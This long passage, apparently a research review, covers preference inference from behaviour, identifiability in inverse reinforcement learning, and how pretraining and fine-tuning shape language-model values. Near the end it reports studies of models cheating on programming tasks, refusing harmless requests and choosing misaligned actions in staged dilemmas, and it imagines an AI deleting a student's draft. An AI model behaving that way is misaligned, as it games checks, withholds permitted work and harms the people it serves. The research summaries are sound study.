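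Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why it should have a full set of preferences of its own.

They illustrate the objection with a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But those facts may not determine which food is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning when he takes whichever is in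 front. So even after removing every error from Joe's choices, the economist could find that they still depend on which food is in front.

This seems right for the cake example, but not for every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, since we can assume people prefer the lower price.

Gambles are a harder case. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

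| | 1 ticket in 100 | 10 tickets in 100 | 89 tickets in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Then he set the gambles out by lottery ticket, much as in the table. Within each pair, the gambles differ only on the first 11 tickets, and the prizes on those tickets are the same in both pairs. His own theory therefore implied that he should prefer either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. He switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. But keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2 would have fit his theory equally well. He may have discovered what he preferred all along, or he may have constructed a new preference to be consistent.

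The objection weakens Goldin and Reck's range of 40% to 85% more than their 73%, because the range assumes that every employee who follows the default has a hidden preference about the pension. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who doubts this can stop at the 73%. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't need an inner agent, because they hold that choices deserve respect whatever lies behind them. They may still need one when they discard choices that a person made while her reasoning was impaired, since somebody has to say what unimpaired reasoning would look like.

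Defenders of purification can reply that policy needs only a consistent ranking. The firm has to set some default, and it can aim to satisfy a coherent set of preferences without claiming that each employee has an inner rational agent who already holds them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a reply of this kind, arguing that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons.

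This answers the complaint about psychology, but the firm still doesn't know which ranking to use. Joe would be consistent whether he always put cake first or always put fruit first. Choosing between the two rankings takes a normative assumption, and a theorem about inferring rewards from behaviour shows that the same problem arises outside cafeterias. The firm could avoid setting a default by making every employee tick "yes" or "no". But that is also a way of putting the question, and some employees who would have followed either default may make up their minds only because the form requires it.

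### What people ask of an AI

Companies that train AI systems on human preferences mostly ask people which of two answers they like better. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people say when they aren't given options. They analysed a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents.

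The half who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it, because respondents had to think of it themselves, much as an employee must opt in to a pension. If the survey had listed truthfulness and invited people to cross out whatever they didn't want, probably far more than 49% would have left it in. The answers averaged 40 words, and half the respondents finished the survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as whatever was "top of mind". If leaving a value out works like following a default, at least 49% want truthfulness, but the survey can't set an upper limit.

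Even the 49% depends on how someone interprets the answers. When two people independently sorted a tenth of them by the values they mentioned, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Respondents also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to cite sources, others to rely on experts, and others to give unpopular views. Two people who both asked for truthfulness could therefore prefer opposite answers to a question about vaccines. Some respondents wanted the AI to do one thing by default and another on request, which they couldn't have expressed by picking the better of two answers.

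The false statements that AI models still make are the weakest evidence Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give that developers have failed to identify what users want, since a developer could know that users want true answers and not know how to build a model that always gives them. The disagreements among respondents are more informative. Some wanted an AI that behaves like a person and others wanted one that doesn't, and they were similarly divided over restrictions on what it may say. A developer could learn more precisely what each of them wants by wording the question better, but would still have to decide whose wishes a single model should follow.

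## Inferring what a person wants from everything they do

Surveys and experiments record only a few of a person's choices. Suppose an observer instead knew what a woman would do in every situation she could face, including how she would answer every question under every possible wording. He could predict her perfectly but might still not know what she wants, because the same behaviour can come from different desires combined with different ways of acting on them.

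### Working backwards from choices

*Reinforcement learning* trains a computer program by giving it numerical rewards and letting it discover which actions earn the most. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward for cleaning a table properly is much harder to write down. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it.

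The observer describes a person's world as a set of situations, the actions she can take in each one, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to every action in every situation. A *policy* specifies what she does in every situation. A perfectly rational person follows the policy that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

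Real people are less consistent, so most methods assume only that they choose better actions more often. In suitable units, the usual formula is:

> value of A − value of B = log (probability of A ÷ probability of B)

Under this model, a man who takes cake three times out of four, and fruit otherwise, would value cake more than fruit by log 3, or about 1.1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and computer scientists arrived at the model separately. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use, researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes recommended on that basis were 16–24% better on the researchers' measure.

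### Wanting the walk or wanting the bread

The formula gives the overall value of an action, including whatever the action leads to. Suppose a woman walks to a bakery every morning. Let x be the reward of the walk and y the reward of the bread, which comes later and so counts for half as much. Her behaviour might show that the trip is worth 10 more to her than staying at home:

- x + 0.5y = 10

She could love the walk and not care about the bread (x = 10, y = 0), or care only about the bread (x = 0, y = 20). If a shop next door starts selling the same bread, what she does will depend on which is true.

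In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that this problem is general. With ten situations and three actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The woman's behaviour supplies only 20 independent ones, because the probabilities of her actions in each situation must add up to 1. The observer can pick any value for being in each of the ten situations, and exactly one reward function will then fit everything she does. Rawat and Rust point out that he can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often she chooses it, which amounts to assuming that she does everything for its own sake, regardless of what follows.

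More data of the right kind solves this problem. If the woman becomes more patient and the later reward counts for 0.9 instead of 0.5, the observer might get a second equation:

- x + 0.9y = 14

Now y must be 10 and x must be 5. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount rates (two degrees of patience), or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can design the environments needs only a few experiments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test of whether data from several people are enough.

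These methods assume that the rewards stay the same while the patience or the environment changes. That is a strong assumption about values, since someone who moves to a different society may come to want different things. The observer also has to know the discount rates. In a small example with only two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every pair of rates fitted some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks, but in the paper's main tests only the true rates fitted.

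The observer must also know how people turn rewards into actions, and no choice of environments can teach him that.

### One slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that knowledge. They call the function that turns what a person wants into what she does a *planner*, p. It includes her intelligence, her biases and her forgetfulness. So:

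> p(R) = policy

The observer knows only the policy. According to their first theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

The second half of the theorem is true by definition. If a planner can produce the observed policy, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore fit the policy perfectly and see no sign of the mistake.

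Suppose somebody offers a man a slice of cake, and he eats it. At least three explanations fit:

| The man | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How he chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Eats |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Eats |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | Eats whatever the rewards are | Eats |

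Someone who wanted to help him should buy him more cake, hide the cake or not bother, depending on which explanation is right.

Watching him for longer doesn't show which of the three he is. Suppose he eats cake at parties but refuses it at breakfast. The rational man wants cake at parties and wants to avoid it at breakfast. The irrational man hates eating it at parties and hates refusing it at breakfast, so he acts against his preferences both times. The indifferent man has two habits and no preferences. An observer who knows the man's whole policy can already predict whether he will eat the next slice, so seeing him eat it adds no information.

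Some people might define wanting something as pursuing it, which would make it impossible for a man to reliably do what he hates. This definition is reasonable, but it is also an assumption about planners. Applied strictly, it means that the smoker who buys cigarettes every day wants them as much as he appears to, and that nobody can be addicted or mistaken. To allow for addiction, we have to relax the definition and say which behaviour counts as a mistake.

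### Half of the worst possible loss

A helper who doesn't know what the man wants may have no safe way to act. The helper's *regret* is the difference between the most reward he could have produced for the man and the reward he did produce. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes his regret at least half as large as the greatest regret possible.

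Suppose having cake and going without can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. Giving cake to someone who values it at −1 and going without at 1 causes a regret of 2, the largest possible. A helper who decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 with both the most extreme cake-lover and the most extreme cake-hater. A helper who favours either action has a higher expected regret with one of them.

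This works for any reward function and its exact opposite. A policy loses under one whatever it earns under the other, so the helper's regrets for the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results. At least one regret must therefore be half that gap or more.

The bound describes the worst case but not its likelihood. If cake-lovers are a thousand times more common than men who eat cake they hate, the helper should give the man cake. But the helper can't learn how common each kind is from the man's behaviour, because both kinds behave identically. The helper needs some other reason to prefer one explanation, and the most defensible candidate is simplicity.

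### Simple explanations of behaviour

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data and choose the simplest, a principle known as *Occam's razor*. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then argue that simplicity doesn't help:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the person's behaviour.
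2. A short program can apply that planner to that reward function and so recover the policy.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the cake example. To get the rational one, for instance, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
4. So these three explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*, are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

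Suppose the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the two short programs add 500. Each degenerate explanation then takes at most 1,000,500 bits. If the explanation most people would find sensible takes 1,100,000 bits, Occam's razor favours the degenerate ones.

Reversing the signs in an explanation is even simpler. The person then wants the opposite of everything, and her planner gets everything backwards. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and adding them makes the program only slightly longer. So for any sensible account of the mother's values and biases, there is another about as complex in which she wants her child to suffer and keeps failing to make it happen.

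The claims in the paper have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour | Proved |
| No policy can guarantee less than half the greatest possible regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate explanations are among the simplest | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing both signs adds little complexity | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
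| The sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones | Argued informally and stated as a conjecture |

The restriction to reasonable languages is necessary because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation is very long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same explanation differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express a few basic steps briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or adding a minus sign. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify. To design a language that made the sensible explanation short, someone would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

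Kolmogorov complexity is only one way to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch how the argument carries over to measures that count a program's running time. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, finds the proof suggestive but says it doesn't clearly extend to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models.

### Whether the sensible explanation is complicated

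Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for their conjecture. First, a sensible explanation would have to describe people's biases in great numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary. People disagree about which answers to Allais's gambles are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

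The first argument is weak because an explanation can be complicated without being more complicated than the alternatives. The mother's behaviour is extremely complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by giving her roughly the desires and biases that a sensible person would ascribe to her. A similar argument would apply to physics, where a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens can't be much longer than the shortest program that produces those events. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists.

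This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the sign reversal. Even if the simplest program contains something like the mother's real desires, taking the highest of several numbers is no simpler than taking the lowest, and writing her child's pain as −1 is no simpler than writing it as 1. An observer who chose the version that happened to be one bit shorter would be using an accident of notation to decide whether she loves her child.

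### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what *ought* to be from what *is* without a further assumption. A person's behaviour is the "is", and her reward function is the "ought". They call the further assumptions *normative assumptions*. These concern which behaviour counts as an error, or which reward functions are likely, and the observer can't learn them from watching her behaviour.

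The comparison fits well if the observer wants to know which of a person's wishes he should satisfy, but less well if he only wants to know what she desires. Her desires may be a psychological fact he can't see, like the disease behind a patient's symptoms. Doctors can diagnose measles without crossing Hume's gap, though they need evidence other than the symptoms they are trying to explain. So the strength of the comparison depends on whether anything inside a person corresponds to R.

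People constantly work out what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share some normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as well. Anyone who designs a method for inferring values has to supply such assumptions too.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explains what can go wrong. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through several nights and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer who thinks her problem is impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and an AI that believed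 this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

A person's bias can even help an observer infer what she wants, if he knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two prizes near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize she prefers, so the observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the prize she likes better, so the observer can tell which one it is.

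Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving through small mazes with rewards on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged their chances of slipping. Half of the agents also made random mistakes. The program inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour, and the researchers measured how much true reward one could earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

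| What the program did | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agents were perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed that they were rational with random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learned their planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from a rational planner and adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the agent was perfectly rational, the program that started from nothing correctly predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the one that started from a rational planner. Yet the rewards that the better predictor had inferred were almost worthless. Good predictions therefore don't show that an observer has understood what somebody wants.

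Shah and colleagues were also cautious about their successes, because they thought the loss from using a neural network that planned only approximately outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For perfectly rational agents, the network earned about 87% of the possible reward, while an exact planner earned 98.1%. But the exact planner did well only where its assumption that the agent was rational was roughly true. It earned 8.7% when an otherwise rational agent made random mistakes, presumably because it treated each mistake as something the agent wanted, and it averaged 71.9% across all twelve agents. On these figures, learning the biases looks more worthwhile than they suggest.

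No humans took part, though, and each agent used the same planner in every maze. Shah and colleagues doubt that people plan the same way across very different tasks. Someone may be careful with money but reckless in love, for example.

### Starting from rewards somebody already knows

The best method in the table needed tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This can work well for mazes, where the researchers set the rewards themselves. It is harder to know exactly how much a mother cares about her child, and anyone who labels her behaviour with a number has already made the judgement that the method was meant to replace.

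Games are an easier case. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, they could infer what the players believed about their chances of winning when they served in different directions. Without further assumptions, they could not have inferred both the players' beliefs and their desires from the same serves.

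A method can be wrong about how people choose without visibly failing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a method still defines a specific reward function, which may not be the one that motivates people. *Supervised Reward Inference*, citing work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, adds that these inferences can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed planner.

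Researchers can also make the assumption true by changing how people respond. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get people to express preferences more in the way a training method assumes. This makes sense if a person already has a definite reward function and only reports it badly. But if she constructs her preference while answering, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people often do, the researchers' instructions help form the preference they are measuring.

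### Settling for what every explanation has in common

An observer who can't find the true reward function can still look for conclusions that hold for every reward function that fits the behavior. This is called *partial identification*. In the bakery example, the trip is worth 10 more than staying at home, whether the woman loves the walk or the bread. If she had to pay a toll worth 11, every explanation would predict that she would usually stay at home. The explanations disagree only about changes that separate the walk from the bread, such as the new shop next door. Rawat and Rust cite recent proofs that important classes of predictions are the same for every reward function that fits.

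Skalse and colleagues have studied how much various reward-learning methods leave undetermined about the rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of work to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs can often predict only a range of actions the agent might take in a new situation.

Partial identification avoids overclaiming, but it still needs some limit on planners. If the observer allows every planner, every reward function fits, so he can conclude nothing about what the person wants. If he allows only planners that get things right more often than not, he can rule out the cake-hater and draw many useful conclusions. The smoker is harder, because under some plausible planners he wants his cigarettes and under others he is failing to resist them. The observer can conclude only that one of these is true.

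### People's judgements of one another's mistakes

People already share some normative assumptions, and an observer could learn these by asking. Most people would say that a man who shouts at his children after a bad day is not doing what he most wants. Enough judgements of this kind might rule out the degenerate explanations.

This assumes that the judgements are reliable, or at least that they have authority. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An explanation of someone's behaviour therefore partly reflects the culture and history of the person giving it. If a woman's village taught her to prize obedience, her neighbours might all consider her rare acts of defiance mistakes. An observer who learned from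 them what counts as an error would conclude that she wanted to obey.

*Preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests that describing someone as having preferences is a stance people take towards her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said something similar about beliefs and desires, which he thought people attribute to a thing because it helps them predict what it will do. In the essay, the purpose of attributing preferences is instead to work out what would satisfy the person. This may explain why predicting her behaviour better isn't enough to establish what she wants.

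### Looking inside the brain

An observer who could see how a person reached her decision would have much more evidence of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. He is betting with great confidence, but her hand is so strong that she can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls. Two rewards could explain her call, though they are exact opposites in this hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

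Suppose the observer can read the procedure in Alice's head. If the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half, she is after Bob. Internal data can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same action.

But the observer can read the procedure only if he knows which part represents her chance of winning, and brain cells aren't labeled. One reader's comment, *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, describes a hypothetical program that minimizes a score, running on a computer that stores positive numbers the way other computers store negative ones. Its wires carry the same signals as those of an ordinary computer running a program that maximizes the score, so nothing in the wires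 makes one program rational and the other perversely irrational. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Such a rule might not need to be elaborate. It could require that anything counted as a preference change more slowly than beliefs do and affect many different decisions. If the brain is built in fairly separate parts, a few requirements like these might pick out just one of them. Brain data might also show that the man at the party weighs up the cake before he eats it, which would be evidence that he isn't indifferent.

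Several parts of the brain might qualify as holding a person's values. The brain systems that drive an animal to seek a reward are partly different from those involved in enjoying it. A smoker's brain might contain one circuit that makes him reach for a cigarette, another that responds when he smokes it, and a third that is active when he thinks about his grandchildren. Neuroscientists could measure all three and predict exactly when he will light up, but to say which circuit holds his values, they would still have to decide whether valuing something means pursuing it, enjoying it or endorsing it on reflection.

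Armstrong gives an example of a simple machine with nothing hidden. Its entire program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another button until somebody flips the switch back. One can say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. One can also say that it always wanted to press the second button and the switch sets it free, or that the switch changes what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit the program exactly.

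Suppose the woman from the village defers to her elders there, stops when she moves to the city, and starts again whenever she goes back. The village may be suppressing her real values, the city may be corrupting them, or she may value different things in different places. A complete record of her brain would include every step of the change, and it might show that she is afraid whenever she is in the village. Many people would then say the village is suppressing her values. They would be assuming that fear distorts what a person wants, but her elders may think fear is how people learn respect.

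## Language models trained on human judgements

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Some researchers hope it can also show what people value, since people wrote most of the text it learns from and judged many of its answers. Engineers can save a copy of the model at any point in its training, go back to that copy, change one thing and train it again. In contrast, nobody recorded how the woman from the village learned to defer to her elders or can raise her again to see what a different childhood would have done.

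### How a model comes to take sides

Training usually has three main stages:

1. *Pretraining*: The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a *base model*, can continue a sermon or a racist rant equally well.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning*: Engineers train the model on examples of requests and good responses, until it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.
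3. *Preference optimisation*: People, or other models, compare pairs of responses. Engineers then adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining, and it often includes practice on problems with a correct answer. Preference optimisation typically assumes that raters choose better responses more often. The same assumption was used to estimate how much a man likes cake, and it has the same weakness here, because choices alone don't reveal what the raters want.

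A model can pick up values at every stage of training without anyone intending it. The training text might contain a thousand stories in which obedient daughters prosper. The example answers might include many polite refusals to take sides, and the raters might prefer answers that agree with them.

The model's answers then influence people, whose writing helps train later models. A student asks about immigration, finds the answer convincing and repeats it online, where the developers of the next model collect it. Models also contribute to training data directly, and now write much of the material for post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Drifts* that programs often both generate and score the responses in widely used preference datasets. Data described as human judgements may therefore include many scores assigned by programs.

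### What people write and what they value

Even a base model can't give an unshaped reading of human values, because selection, culture and upbringing had already shaped the people who wrote its training text. It also learns only from what people write down. A mother may get up at night for her daughter for years and never mention it, while a man with strong views on immigration posts about them every day.

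Post-training can make a model worse at predicting how people respond. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and tested how well models predicted each response. Post-trained models nearly always predicted worse than the base models they came from. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but in one family of models the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the base models kept improving.

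The post-trained models' single most likely answer was right less often than the base model's, so their worse predictions can't be explained only by their answers varying too little to match erratic human ones. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human habits of reasoning with correct answers. Post-training doesn't have to make predictions worse, because Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of these experiments, predicted new experiments better than its base model.

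These experiments measured behaviour, such as whether somebody recognises "bloodshed" as a word, and predicting behaviour is not the same as knowing what someone wants. The models also weren't much good at telling individuals apart. When Binz and colleagues added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details, the predictions barely changed.

A model might still reflect what people value on average, but it matters which people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reviews earlier work on this. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback had moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. More recently, Lily Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of the models tested.

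### Following opinions through training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models' opinions changed during post-training. They selected 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics, from those that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots. At intervals during training, they generated five answers to every question and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the classification 92% of the time. The researchers defined a model's "value" on a topic, such as immigration, as the average probability of each stance in its answers on that topic.

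That is a thin notion of a value. Two people may both oppose immigration, one because he fears for his wages and the other because she dislikes foreigners, and this measure would treat them as the same.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on each of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with an older chatbot that often declined to take sides, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by a model. After training on WildChat, the smallest model was much more likely to give neutral answers about immigration (an increase of 0.38), and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the same model became more supportive (an increase of 0.15) and hardly more neutral. These changes matched the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach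 models to follow instructions, and nobody had chosen them for the views on immigration they contain.

Preference optimisation had less effect, according to Bhatia and colleagues. They tried three common methods, known as PPO, DPO and SIMPO, on a popular preference dataset and measured the change in the probability of a supportive answer:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
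| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

They call these changes minimal, which seems too strong. The largest, 0.27, exceeds the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, though the topics differ. Their explanation for the small changes is more convincing. In ordinary preference data, the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same side and differ in length or tone, so raters have little chance to express a view on immigration.

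To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response in favour of something and one against it, and labelled the favourable response as preferred. On immigration, PPO left the probability of support unchanged, SIMPO raised it by 0.15 and DPO raised it by 0.53. PPO penalises a model for departing from its starting point, and SIMPO largely stops changing the model once the preferred response is more likely by a set margin. So even if raters had perfectly clear values, the values a model learned would depend on which training method an engineer chose.

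These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested much more capable ones. They gave base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions. The two groups chose wrongly in staged dilemmas, refused harmless requests and cheated on programming tasks at very similar rates. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other models. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning, since all the models had been through both.

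Engineers can know that a trait appears after fine-tuning and still not know how to remove it. In a follow-up, the team at Google DeepMind reports that filtering out training examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### Crossing the text with the fine-tuning

To learn what pretraining contributes, researchers have to vary the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then asked each one what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations where misbehaving would help the assistant.

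| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the text. Tice and colleagues had written them around the same situations as the questions, but the good stories also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching stories. The bad stories made no difference on those questions. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories still made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

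Tice and colleagues studied how AI systems behave and not what people value, but the same method could be used on an opinion about obedience. A full design would cross two collections of text with two sets of fine-tuning examples. These invented figures are the percentage of answers that favour obedience:

| | Fine-tuning set 1 | Fine-tuning set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 20 | 50 |
| Text B | 40 | 70 |

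Here text B adds 20 points whichever examples follow it, and set 2 adds 30 points whichever text came before, so each contribution has a definite size. If the last figure were 45 instead of 70, set 2 would add 30 points after text A but only 5 after text B, which would be an interaction, as with the children who rebelled in one kind of home and obeyed in the other. Researchers would also have to train each of the four models several times, because chance factors such as the order of the examples affect the result.

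Interaction also appears in experiments. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the bad stories made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but fewer than the ordinary model afterwards. Extra exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Something similar may happen with good traits. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that acquired compassion for animals late in pretraining and kept it through training on code, but lost some of it when trained to be helpful.

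Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets, three times per combination. They then compared the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting by base model scored 0.104 and sorting by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. The researchers found the same pattern in four combinations that other people had trained.

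Grouping by base model was clearly better, but 0.104 is still a loose grouping. The base models differed in design and size as well as in training text, so the experiment can't show that the text caused the difference. Training new base models would have been too expensive.

Itzhak and colleagues seem to contradict Bhatia and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mattered most, but the first team measured biases and the second measured opinions. Also, a training stage can account for differences between models only if researchers vary it, just as heritability depends on how much genes vary in the population studied. If Bhatia and colleagues had fine-tuned on two datasets that expressed the same views on immigration, fine-tuning would have seemed to matter much less.

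A complete two-by-two experiment could therefore separate the effects of different stages of training on a model's opinions, at least for the text and examples it used. It would not separate the evolved tendencies, culture, upbringing and second thoughts that formed the writers' values, because each page of the text already combines them.

### Whether a model has anything stable to read

Researchers disagree about whether models have settled values or merely produce whatever answer the question suggests. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the case for settled values. They listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a spread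 σ(x), and:

> probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. If the scores fit well, the answers follow an underlying order. The scores fitted better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples tested showed circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that decided every pair by tossing a coin would show them in a quarter of triples.

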